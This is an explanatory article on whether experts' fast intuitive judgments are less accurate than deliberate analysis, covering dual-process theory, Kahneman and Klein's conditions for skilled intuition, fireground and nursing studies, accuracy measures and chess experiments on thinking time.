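# Are fast intuitive expert judgments less accurate than deliberate analysis?

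## What is a fast judgment, and how is its accuracy measured?

Expert judgment is the estimate or decision that an experienced person gives where no measurement settles the matter. Doctors, engineers, intelligence analysts and loan officers all make such judgments, and they can make them quickly or slowly. For example, a loan officer with twenty years' experience may be asked how likely a small manufacturer is to repay a loan. She can read the application and give her first impression, "about 80%", within a minute. She can also spend a day working through the accounts, looking up how often similar firms have failed and checking her reasons before she gives a number. The bank loses money by relying on first impressions if the extra work would improve the estimate, and by paying for that work if it wouldn't. In firefighting and emergency medicine, experts often don't have time for the slower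 analysis.

Reputation is a poor guide to accuracy. Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, reported experiments in which people took slow thinking as a sign of intelligence and reliability, even when fast thinking was equally accurate.

Researchers in heuristics and biases study mental shortcuts and the systematic errors they cause, and tend to be sceptical of experts. Researchers in naturalistic decision making study how experienced people decide in real settings, often under time pressure, and tend to admire what they find. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, a leading figure from each field, tried to map their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They had expected to disagree on many issues but found that they agreed on most.

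### Intuition and analysis

An intuitive judgment comes to mind quickly, without conscious steps the judge could report. For example, a loan officer may have a feeling about a firm but be unable to say which line of the application caused it. Deliberate analysis means reaching a judgment by conscious steps, such as comparing options, calculating or checking reasons.

Herbert Simon, whose work with William Chase on chess masters shaped the field, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory and gives access to stored information that contains the answer. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill would be recognizing the illness in much the same way she notices that a friend looks tired.

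Kahneman and Klein endorse this as a definition of skilled intuition, but quick answers also come to people who have no relevant patterns to recognise. When asked to predict the final grades of a student who read fluently at age four, most people immediately think of grades as impressive as the early reading, although early reading only weakly predicts grades. They have answered an easier question without noticing. Defining fast judgment as recognition alone would exclude such errors and partly decide how accurate it is before anyone had measured it.

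Most expert work mixes intuition and analysis. The fire commanders Klein studied, for example, usually thought of a single plan immediately, then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1984) treats intuition and analysis as the ends of a continuum, with a large middle region called quasi-rationality, or common sense. People at the analytical end work slowly, know what they are doing and apply their method consistently, while those at the intuitive end work quickly, with little awareness and less consistency. People are confident in their method when they work analytically and in their answer when they work intuitively.

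### One kind of thinking or two?

Dual-process theory is the best-known account of how intuitive judgment differs from deliberate analysis. It distinguishes System 1, the automatic and almost effortless operations that produce an intuitive answer, from System 2, the controlled and effortful operations that most people need to multiply 17 by 24. In the most common version of the theory, an automatic process produces a first answer, which the person may or may not then check.

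In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013), two of the theory's main developers, now avoid the "System" labels and write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing. They define Type 2 by its use of working memory, the small mental store in which people hold and manipulate information, and by hypothetical thinking, which means reasoning about a supposition while keeping it separate from what one believes. Differences in speed, awareness and accuracy often accompany these features but do not define the two types. Evans and Stanovich therefore reject the common popular account in which fast thinking is also unconscious and prone to error, while slow thinking is conscious and correct. Either type can produce right or biased answers, and a fast response does not prove that Type 1 processing was at work.

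Other psychologists doubt that there are two types. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011), argue that features such as speed and effort vary by degree and do not always occur together. They point out that six two-way contrasts allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which a strict two-system theory would predict only two. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist holds so strict a view and that one defining contrast is enough. Their reply is fair, but it makes speed and error mere correlates of the two types, so the theory alone cannot establish whether the loan officer's quick answer is worse than her slow one.

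Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also hold that people can apply the same rule intuitively or deliberately. One such rule is to bet on the name you recognise. Researchers who deliberately applied it to 128 men's singles matches at Wimbledon predicted the winners at least as well as the official rankings did. On this view, accuracy depends on how well a rule suits its environment, and deliberate judgments are not generally more accurate.

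It can be hard to tell whether an answer came from intuition or deliberation. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. The usual explanation is that people think of 10 intuitively and correct it to 5 by deliberating. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviewed experiments that tested this explanation by having people answer twice, first under time pressure, often while also doing a memory task, and then with unlimited time. People whose final answer was correct had often given the same answer the first time.

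The wrong answer is just as hard to reconcile with the usual explanation. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, looked at the spread of answers in two published experiments. About 60% of people answered 10 cents, about a third answered 5 cents, and very few gave anything else. Intuitive estimates normally scatter around a value, so answers concentrated on two exact values suggest that both groups were calculating and that the larger group did the wrong calculation.

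Deliberation can still improve accuracy. De Neys cites one of the largest studies of such reasoning problems, in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll found that accuracy fell from 62% to 52% when they limited people's chance to deliberate. These problems were short puzzles, very different from assessing a loan application. De Neys also concedes that researchers haven't agreed on how many seconds separate intuition from deliberation, so a sceptic can always object that the "fast" group had time to think a little.

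Researchers still disagree about the mechanisms behind intuitive and deliberate judgments. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, instructed 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately and found that a single model could account for both. In this model, people process information in parallel until one option clearly prevails, according to the University of Mannheim's *New Publication*. The disagreement over mechanisms matters little for measuring accuracy, because a researcher can define a fast judgment by its conditions (one minute, no notes, no calculator) and score it without knowing how the expert reached it.

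### Four different comparisons

A bank that distrusts its loan officer's first impressions can tell her to take a day before deciding, replace her with a scoring formula, convene a committee, or replace a one-line questionnaire with a two-day workshop. Researchers have studied each of these remedies. They raise different questions, but people often cite the research as if it all addressed the same one.

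Only the first remedy compares the same expert thinking fast and thinking slowly. The second compares an expert with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the information so that the same inputs always give the same answer. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such comparisons in 1954, and the rule did better than the expert in almost all of them. But the experts may have thought for a minute or for a week, so these results provide little evidence about how speed affects accuracy.

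Members of a committee or team can share information and catch one another's mistakes, which a lone forecaster can't do by thinking for longer. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. Within the project that won, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

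The workshop is a form of elicitation, which means any procedure for getting estimates from experts. A long elicitation usually gives experts more time, as well as agreed definitions, background reading and a chance to revise. The experts who agree to spend two days on it may also differ from those who quickly fill in a form. When the answers change, it is hard to tell which of these differences caused the change.

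### Scoring against a model or against the outcome

Much of the research on intuitive error compares people's answers with those of a normative model, a rule for how one ought to reason, rather than with real outcomes. Researchers count any departure from the model's answer as a mistake. Hammond and colleagues call this an indirect comparison and point out that intuition can never do better than the model.

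Suppose that 1 patient in 100 has a disease, and that a test detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 9% of the healthy. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given new evidence, a flagged patient has about a 9% chance of being ill. If a doctor's estimate is scored against this figure, the best she can do is match it, and any other answer counts as an error. But she might also see the patient, notice that his skin looks grey, and say 40%. If 40% of such patients turn out to be ill, her estimate is accurate but still counts as an error.

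Hammond and colleagues raise two further objections to indirect comparisons. Scholars disagree about which normative model is right. Also, the model in such a study always has the correct information and makes no mistakes, while people who analyse a real problem run short of time, lack data, choose the wrong equation or get the arithmetic wrong. An indirect comparison therefore measures how far intuition falls short of perfect analysis. Finding out whether the same doctor would have done better by analysing the case herself requires a direct comparison, in which one person judges both intuitively and analytically and the researcher scores both answers against the truth. Hammond's team did this with 21 highway engineers.

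The ceiling does not apply to comparisons like Meehl's, because the researcher also scores the formula against outcomes, so it can do worse than the expert. Naturalistic research has a different problem. It often has no outcome scores and identifies experts by their peers' opinions. Kahneman and Klein note that experienced clinicians may well be more accurate than novices but less accurate than a simple statistical model. Naturalistic researchers would correctly call such clinicians experts, even though researchers in Meehl's tradition would also be right to call them suboptimal.

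### Measures of accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast; lower is better. The original version adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the loan officer gives the firm an 80% chance of repaying, and so a 20% chance of defaulting. If the firm repays, she scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. If it defaults, she scores (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28.

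Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages a score of 0.32, which Kokotajlo places roughly in the middle of the field in the forecasting tournament. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50. Random guessing scored slightly higher, 0.53, in one year of the tournament because some questions had more than two possible answers. Many researchers use a version that counts only one of the two results, which halves every score, so numbers from different studies can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

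Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events to which she gives an 80% probability occur. A good forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to separate cases that will turn out differently. If one loan in ten defaults, an officer who gives every applicant a 10% chance of default is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good borrower from a bad one. Her Brier score is 0.18. Suppose a colleague gives 40% to the riskiest fifth of applicants and 2.5% to the rest, and both figures prove correct. He is equally well calibrated, but he gets a better score of 0.135 because he discriminates between applicants. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported calibration and discrimination separately in an earlier study of political experts.

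When experts give quantities or ratings, researchers often measure accuracy by the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes, as Hammond and colleagues did. Correlation shows whether the expert puts cases in the right order and spaces them sensibly, but not whether the numbers are right. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and the expert says 110, 120 and 130, the correlation is a perfect 1.0 even though every answer is 100 too high.

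Mean squared error does register that kind of mistake, and it splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the judgments

Bias is the average error in one direction. Variance measures noise, the unwanted scatter among judgments that should be the same. Suppose the true value is 40 and four experts say 40, 50, 50 and 60. Their errors are 0, 10, 10 and 20, so the average squared error is 150. The mean judgment is 50, so the bias is 10. The variance of the judgments is 50, and adding it to the squared bias of 100 gives the average squared error.

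Separating bias from noise matters because a day of analysis could reduce one and leave the other unchanged, or even make it worse. Kahneman and Klein observe that experts who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. According to Sundh and colleagues, this inconsistency, or noise, usually limits human judgment more than bias does.

Fast and slow judgments also tend to produce different patterns of error. Sundh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated areas. When participants were given a triangle's base and height as numbers and could calculate the area, most answers were exactly right and a few were badly wrong. When they had to judge an irregular blob by eye, almost every answer was off, and the errors followed a bell curve. In the team's fitted statistical model, the typical share of answers affected by error was 5% for the calculation and 92% for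 the blob.

With errors like these, the choice of measure can determine which judge counts as more accurate. If an intuitive judge is off by 10 on every one of 100 cases, and an analyst is exactly right on 95 and off by 60 on the other five, the analyst's average error is 3 and the intuitive judge's is 10. But the analyst's mean squared error is 180 and the intuitive judge's is 100, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The right measure for the bank depends on whether it can survive a large error.

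### Easy cases and quick answers

Comparing the accuracy of an expert's quick and slow past decisions can be misleading, because experts answer easy cases faster.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, of which 80 are clear and 20 obscure. She spends ten seconds on each clear scan and gets 76 right, or 95%. She spends a minute on each obscure scan and gets 12 right, or 60%. Her fast judgments are more accurate than her slow ones, but she made them on easier scans. If she had rushed the obscure scans, she might have got only 10 right, so comparing her fast and slow judgments can hide the benefit of slowing down.

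The same confusion affects attempts to infer the type of thinking from response times. *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) discusses a critique by Krajbich and co-authors of studies that treat the quicker of two responses as the intuitive one. Krajbich's team argued that sequential sampling models explain the timing differences better. In these models, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. Strong evidence reaches the threshold sooner, so an easy choice is quick without any change in the kind of thinking.

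Comparing people instead of cases can bias the result in favour of slow judgment. Kokotajlo reports that volunteers in the forecasting tournament who deliberated longer tended to be more accurate, but they may also have been more diligent or better informed. De Neys notes a similar pattern in reasoning research, where people who give the supposedly deliberate answer take longer and also score higher on tests of cognitive ability.

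A fair test has to control how long experts take and hold the cases constant. One way is to ask each expert for a quick answer and then a considered one, but the first answer may influence the second. Randomly assigning cases to a short or long time limit avoids that problem, but it makes experts work at a pace they might never choose.

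## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

Researchers cannot randomly assign short or long time limits to decisions at real fires. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) instead interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. Each commander told the whole story of an incident. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline, asking what he had noticed and ordered, and what else he could have done.

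Kahneman and Klein recall that commanders under pressure considered only one option most of the time, though the team had expected them to compare just two. The interviews covered 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently, and commanders took less than a minute over 132 of them. At 127 points, they recognised a familiar type of situation and knew the usual response. They compared options at 18 and had to invent a response at 11.

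One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it and talked over many of their decisions in groups. They compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points there, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. Group discussion may explain part of the difference, but the commanders seem to have deliberated mostly when they had little experience to draw on.

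The study helped to found the field of naturalistic decision making, which took shape in 1989. A year earlier, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner, and the US Navy responded by starting a research programme on decisions under stress. About 30 researchers who had studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, army officers and others met to look for what their findings had in common.

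### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's team called its account of the commanders' thinking the recognition-primed decision model. The commander first matches the scene to a prototype, a general picture he has formed from many earlier fires. The colour of the smoke, the type of building and the way the fire is spreading help him find the match. The prototype gives him expectations about what will happen next and a usual course of action. He imagines carrying out that action in the building in front of him. If he foresees no serious problem, he gives the order. Otherwise he adapts the plan, and if he can't fix it, he imagines the next most typical action. He may go through several plans this way without comparing them side by side.

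One commander went through four plans in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was dangling from the metal supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The standard rescue harness straps on from the front, but she was face down. The commander imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He considered a rescue strap, which had the same drawbacks, and then a different way of using it, which was too complicated to explain to the crew. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It fastens easily from behind with one buckle, so he sent for it.

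The belt was a poor choice. Such belts are sized to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender, so she slipped out. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists, but he had not thought of it at the time. Herbert Simon called this way of choosing satisficing, which means taking an option that seems good enough without searching for the best. It saves time, but the decision-maker may never consider a better option.

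Commanders also noticed when a situation did not fit a familiar pattern. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect was unusual for a house fire.

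### Chess masters and neonatal nurses

The model grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters think aloud while they chose a move. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) that the masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves and found fewer good ones. The masters then explored a promising move in depth, much as a fire commander imagines carrying out a plan.

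In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested chess players' memory by briefly showing them a board. Masters could reconstruct a position from a real game much better than novices, but they had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces. They estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which Kahneman and Klein say take about a decade of serious play to learn. Recognition explains how a master can find a good move quickly, but timed games are needed to measure how much the move would improve if he had longer to think.

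The best-known medical example is a 1993 study of neonatal intensive care nurses, which Kahneman and Klein describe. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. When the interviewers took them through particular cases, the nurses identified a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and used the findings to train new staff.

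Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same kind of interview to study how nurses detect necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the infants who develop it. Most infants in intensive care show at least one of the early signs at some point, so a single sign means little. After one or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, an experienced nurse began to look for others. If she found two or more together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. Militello wrote this down as a framework for new nurses, so knowledge that begins as intuition can sometimes become a procedure.

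### What the interviews cannot show

These studies are good evidence that experienced people often decide by recognition, but much weaker evidence that the decisions were right. Klein's team said it was studying how the commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly, and it found errors of judgment in some of the incidents.

The choice of experts is one weakness. Some fire departments picked which officers the team could interview, and nurse managers nominated Militello's 14 experts. Larrick and Feiler warn that someone can reason impeccably and have a fine reputation without being good at the task, as an eloquent astrologer might. Militello was surprised to find few differences between her experts and five nurses with one to three years in intensive care. She suggested that two years may be enough to learn the skill. The managers' nominations also may not have tracked skill very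 closely, and a sample of 19 nurses is too small to tell which explanation is right.

A few remembered incidents also can't establish a nurse's success rate. Militello began by asking each nurse for a case in which she had suspected the disease and been right. Although she also asked for false alarms and missed cases, this doesn't show how common each was. Suppose a nurse suspects an infection in 40 infants over a year, 10 of whom have one, and misses another 5 infected infants. She can truthfully describe ten cases in which she suspected an infection before a blood test confirmed it, even though three-quarters of her suspicions were wrong and she missed a third of the infections.

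The fireground figures also depend on how the researchers counted decisions. Commanders often could not name an alternative to what they did, so the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. Counting these moments as decisions raises the share of decisions made without comparing options. But the interviewers always looked for signs of deliberation first and accepted another explanation only when they found none, so they did not steer commanders toward describing recognition.

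### The two conditions

An expert's story cannot establish that an intuition was accurate, so Kahneman and Klein looked at how the expert could have learned to be accurate. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning observable signs reliably related to the outcome. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

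Firefighting usually meets both conditions. A building that is about to collapse probably gives signs of it, and experienced commanders have seen many fires and get rapid feedback. If they are spraying water on the true source of a fire, the smoke should turn white within about a minute, and if it stays dark, they have misjudged where the fire is. Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

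The expert doesn't have to be able to name the cues, and the cues don't have to predict the outcome with certainty. A skilled poker player loses many hands, but she can learn to identify good bets because they pay off over time.

Satisfying both conditions does not guarantee skill. Talent also matters, and most dedicated chess players never become grandmasters. Kahneman and Klein note that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but a player's looks often swayed them. Larrick and Feiler add that people stop improving if their practice never becomes harder. A doctor who spends 10,000 hours on elementary cases may be no better at difficult ones.

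Conversely, an expert can sometimes acquire skill without much personal feedback. A medical student can learn the signs of each disease from research on thousands of patients instead of by trial and error. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. The student still needs to practise applying what she has read, but the second condition is less demanding for her than for someone starting from nothing.

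The argument is weakest on how to measure validity. Kahneman and Klein give no threshold for when an environment is valid enough, and they admit that it can be hard to tell. Their example is Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. They infer that the task is impossible. But if the experts' failure is the evidence that valid cues are missing, the lack of cues cannot independently explain the failure. Another group, or a formula, might find cues that these experts missed. The inference is safer for share prices, because economists have a separate reason to expect price changes to be unpredictable.

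When the conditions are met, another method may still do better than intuition. Kahneman and Klein believe that formulas can beat people even in highly predictable environments, where an occasional lapse of attention can make a person fail.

### Kind and wicked environments

An early twentieth-century physician in New York was famous for detecting typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He went round the ward feeling patients' tongues and predicting who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Plenty of practice and feedback made him more confident in a useless method.

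Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, use the case to explain why feedback can mislead. They distinguish the setting in which people learn from the one in which they apply what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically, in which case more experience may not help.

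Experts can come to trust a poor intuition because they never see some of the outcomes. Suppose a loan officer believes that nervous business owners are bad risks. Out of 100 applicants, she lends to the 80 who seem confident, and 72 of them repay. She refuses the 20 nervous ones, of whom 18 would have repaid. The repayment rate is 90% in both groups, so nervousness doesn't predict repayment. But she only learns whether the first group repays, and a 90% success rate looks like proof that she is good at reading people.

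Other mismatches come from the expert's own actions, or from a change in the people she is judging. Hogarth and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who has learned that high scorers on a test do well in the job. If the firm gives high scorers the best mentors, their later success is partly due to the mentoring. If the local university lowers its admission standards without the manager knowing, he will keep expecting strong candidates who no longer apply. Managers may also abandon a new process after a bad start and never find out that it would have worked.

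A kind environment can still be unpredictable. Someone who guesses coin flips sees every result immediately and in full, but can never learn to guess better. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be less accurate in a kind environment with a lot of random error than in some wicked ones. So even when feedback is accurate, one still has to check whether valid cues exist.

Organisations can sometimes make an environment kinder. Hogarth and Soyer had people watch simulated outcomes one after another before estimating probabilities. The participants then gave quite accurate answers to problems that people typically get wrong.

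### Confidence and the illusion of validity

Experts can't reliably tell whether an intuition is sound by how confident they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would perform. He learned from the training school's statistics that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as confident about the next candidates. He named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

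Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. A loan officer who hears from three people that a firm is well run may feel very sure of it. But if all three got their opinion from the owner, she is relying on a single biased source.

In typical studies, people who say they are 90% sure are right about 70% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler. Weather forecasters are an exception. When American meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They forecast every day and find out within a day whether they were right. Other people know that the forecasters' confidence is reliable only because researchers compared thousands of forecasts with the weather.

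Experts are better at noticing that a situation is strange than at noticing that their own judgment is unfounded. The officer in the burning house could tell that the heat and the quiet did not belong together. He would have had no similar warning if a wrong idea had come to mind and seemed right. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the expert's history of learning, regardless of who the expert is or how sure he feels.

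Institutions may make matters worse by promoting confident people. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that the selection of business leaders favours lucky risk takers, who then mistake their luck for good instincts.

### Skill at one task and not at another

Professions rarely pass or fail these tests as a whole. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds. The decision researchers who were unimpressed had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while the cognitive psychologists who were impressed had mostly chosen experts on static things, such as physicists.

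Shanteau reviewed the evidence and found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The tasks that experts do well tend to involve predictable problems that recur often. Experts have feedback, decision aids and objective methods of analysis. They can break the problem into parts, they agree on what they are looking at, and everyone expects some errors. It also helps if they judge unchanging objects rather than behaviour. These features are typical but not required. Fires and aircraft in flight change constantly, so if fire commanders and test pilots are skilled, a static task can't be essential.

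Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at only some of a profession's tasks fractionated expertise, and they believe it is normal. An auditor may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than they predict hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

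The two tasks may feel the same to the analyst because she uses the same knowledge of the company for both, and she has good reason to trust that knowledge for the first. Her clients can't easily see where it stops being reliable either. People who ask whether to trust "an experienced analyst" or "a good doctor" leave out the most important detail, the particular judgment they want the expert to make.

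### Where Kahneman and Klein still differed

In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman and Klein both said that executives should check their intuitions before acting on them, but disagreed about how much weight an intuition deserves when a problem is new. Klein thought that an executive's intuition could be useful in decisions such as entering a market or buying a company, because these have enough structure even though they aren't highly predictable. Kahneman trusted intuition much less when a problem was unique or nearly so.

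Klein and Kahneman also disagreed about checklists. Klein was happy for pilots to use them before take-off, but was less keen on them in ambiguous situations, where it takes expertise to tell whether a condition on the list applies. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most in unpredictable situations, because checklists can keep them from becoming overconfident. They may have had different kinds of list in mind. Klein was thinking of rules for what to do, while Kahneman wanted questions about the process, such as whether several sources for a figure were independent.

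Kahneman advised people to postpone intuition for as long as possible. He said that someone who puts a price on a company too early will give that number too much weight. Klein worried that methods for preventing errors can also prevent insights. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (2015), he argued that good performance requires both fewer errors and more insights, and that researchers in heuristics and biases concentrate on the errors. Neither man offered a measurement of how many insights a more careful procedure prevents, which an organisation would need to know to choose between their positions.

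### Simple rules as another source of good intuition

A fast judgment can also be accurate because the judge uses a simple rule that suits the task, such as betting on the tennis player whose name they recognise. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call such rules fast-and-frugal heuristics. Another is take-the-best, in which a person compares two options on the most informative cue and ignores everything else unless there is a tie.

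A fast-and-frugal rule, even one about recognising names, differs from the recognition that Klein studied. A fire commander needs a large store of specific patterns, which he can acquire only through experience, whereas a newcomer can use a fast-and-frugal rule on her first day. The rule will work if it matches the statistics of the task, even if she doesn't know why. Name recognition works in tennis, for instance, because people are more likely to have heard of players who win.

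Experts sometimes use simple rules too. Klein describes a 2009 study in which Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked burglars, police officers and novices to judge which homes were attractive targets. Take-the-best described the choices of the burglars and the police, while the novices weighed and added several cues. But the burglars relied on whether the house had an alarm, and the police on whether it had easy access through ground-floor doors and windows. At most one group can have started with the most informative cue, so an expert who uses a simple rule may still rely on the wrong cue.

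Klein would have liked the researchers to find out how the burglars perceived a house. Whether a first-floor window offers a way in may depend on the type of window, the cover from nearby trees and how athletic the burglar is. A rule that treats access as a yes-or-no cue leaves out the skill of recognising a way in.

The two accounts call for different checks. Anyone can test a simple rule by applying it to past cases and counting how often it is right, without knowing who uses it. A commander's recognition is much harder to write down, so we have to test his judgments or, failing that, look at where and how he learned. Kahneman and Klein expect intuitions from general heuristics to be less reliable than those from specific experience, while Gigerenzer's school expects a rule suited to its environment to do almost as well as laborious analysis. Both can be right about different tasks, since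 a rule that works well in one environment may fail in another.

### A checklist for three jobs

The table applies four questions to a firefighter, a stock picker and a psychotherapist. Each column covers one particular judgment, because the answers could differ for another part of the same job.

| Question | Firefighter: is this house about to collapse? | Stock picker: will this share beat the market? | Psychotherapist: how will this patient be in five years? |
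|---|---|---|---|
| Are there valid cues? | Yes, such as heat, sound and the feel of the roof | Almost none that the price does not already reflect | Probably weak ones |
| Has the judge practised on many similar cases? | Yes, for ordinary buildings | Yes, but with little to learn | Many patients, but few whose later lives are known |
| Is feedback quick and clear? | Usually | Quick, but mostly a matter of luck | No, it is late, sparse and ambiguous |
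| Did the judge learn from a fair sample of outcomes? | Mostly | Not if failed funds and investors have dropped out of sight | No, if only some patients stay in touch |
| How far to trust the intuition | Act on it if time is short | Not at all | Very little |

The firefighter's answers would change at a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel frame, where a commander's experience with house fires may be of little use. The stock picker's answers would change if she were valuing the company instead of predicting its share price, since Larrick and Feiler consider valuation a predictable task at which people can become expert. The psychotherapist has better grounds for trusting her sense of how a patient is reacting during a session, because she can see within minutes whether a remark has upset or helped him.

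## Do experts do better when they take more time?

An expert who has learned valid cues from good feedback may still improve on her first answer by thinking longer. To test this, researchers compare quick and slower answers to the same problem. Chess suits this research because computer programs now play much better than any human and can grade every move. Players also have Elo ratings, which measure skill from their results against one another. A strong club player might be rated 1,800, and most grandmasters are rated about 2,500. In medicine, researchers can give many doctors the same written case and check their answers against the correct diagnosis.

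### First and final moves in chess

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players chess problems with a clear best move. They used a chess program to compare the quality of the first move each player named with that of the move the player chose after five minutes. The stronger players, whose ratings averaged 2,194, found better moves by thinking longer, and so did the weaker players. Both groups improved on easy and difficult problems.

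However, the first move a player names may not be the one he would play if he had to move at once. He may name a capture only because he wants to check it first, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of thinking.

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), Medvegy, Raab and colleagues showed four chess positions to 34 players, most of them competitors at a European university championship. The players had 15 seconds to write down the best move and another 45 seconds to list other moves they were considering. They then had four minutes to calculate before keeping or changing their first choice. Two grandmasters, helped by the chess program Stockfish, rated each move from 1 for a blunder to 5 for the best move. The average rating was 3.05 for the first choices and 3.36 for the final ones.

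The weaker players accounted for the improvement. The ten masters, whose average rating was 2,506, did no better with the extra time, although their moves averaged 3.75 out of 5, which left room to improve. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and ten masters facing four positions provide only 40 pairs of moves. Everyone gave the quick answer first, so the masters may have repeated theirs out of confidence. The result suggests that the benefit of thinking shrinks as skill grows, but it doesn't show that masters gain nothing.

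Extra time improved players' moves in tactical positions, where a short sequence of forced moves can decide the game, but made no significant difference in strategic positions, which call for a long-term plan. A player who overlooks a single reply in a tactical position may lose, and he can find that reply by working through the possibilities. The strategic positions gave players fewer chances to make a large mistake and less to calculate.

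Skill can matter far more than time. In Adriaan de Groot's early research, the world champion understood strategic positions better after five seconds than a candidate master did after 15 minutes. But this compares two different players, and the champion might have understood the positions even better with 15 minutes.

### Is the first option the best one?

Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed in 2003 that experienced people often use a heuristic called take-the-first. According to their theory, an expert thinks of good options before bad ones, so she can choose the first that comes to mind and stop searching. In their research on athletes, experts stopped after thinking of three or four options and chose the first one more than 60% of the time.

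The chess masters' results partly fitted the theory. Their first candidate moves were better than their second and third, while weaker players' moves showed no such order. But the theory predicted that masters would list fewer candidates than the weakest group, and they listed slightly more, an average of 3.6 against 2.8, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test online, using the same positions and time limits, with 92 somewhat weaker players, whose average official rating was below 2,000. This time, the first option was not clearly better than the later ones. The players made it their final choice in only 37% of cases and abandoned it more often in tactical positions than in strategic ones. Raab and colleagues concluded that take-the-first becomes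 reliable only at higher levels of skill.

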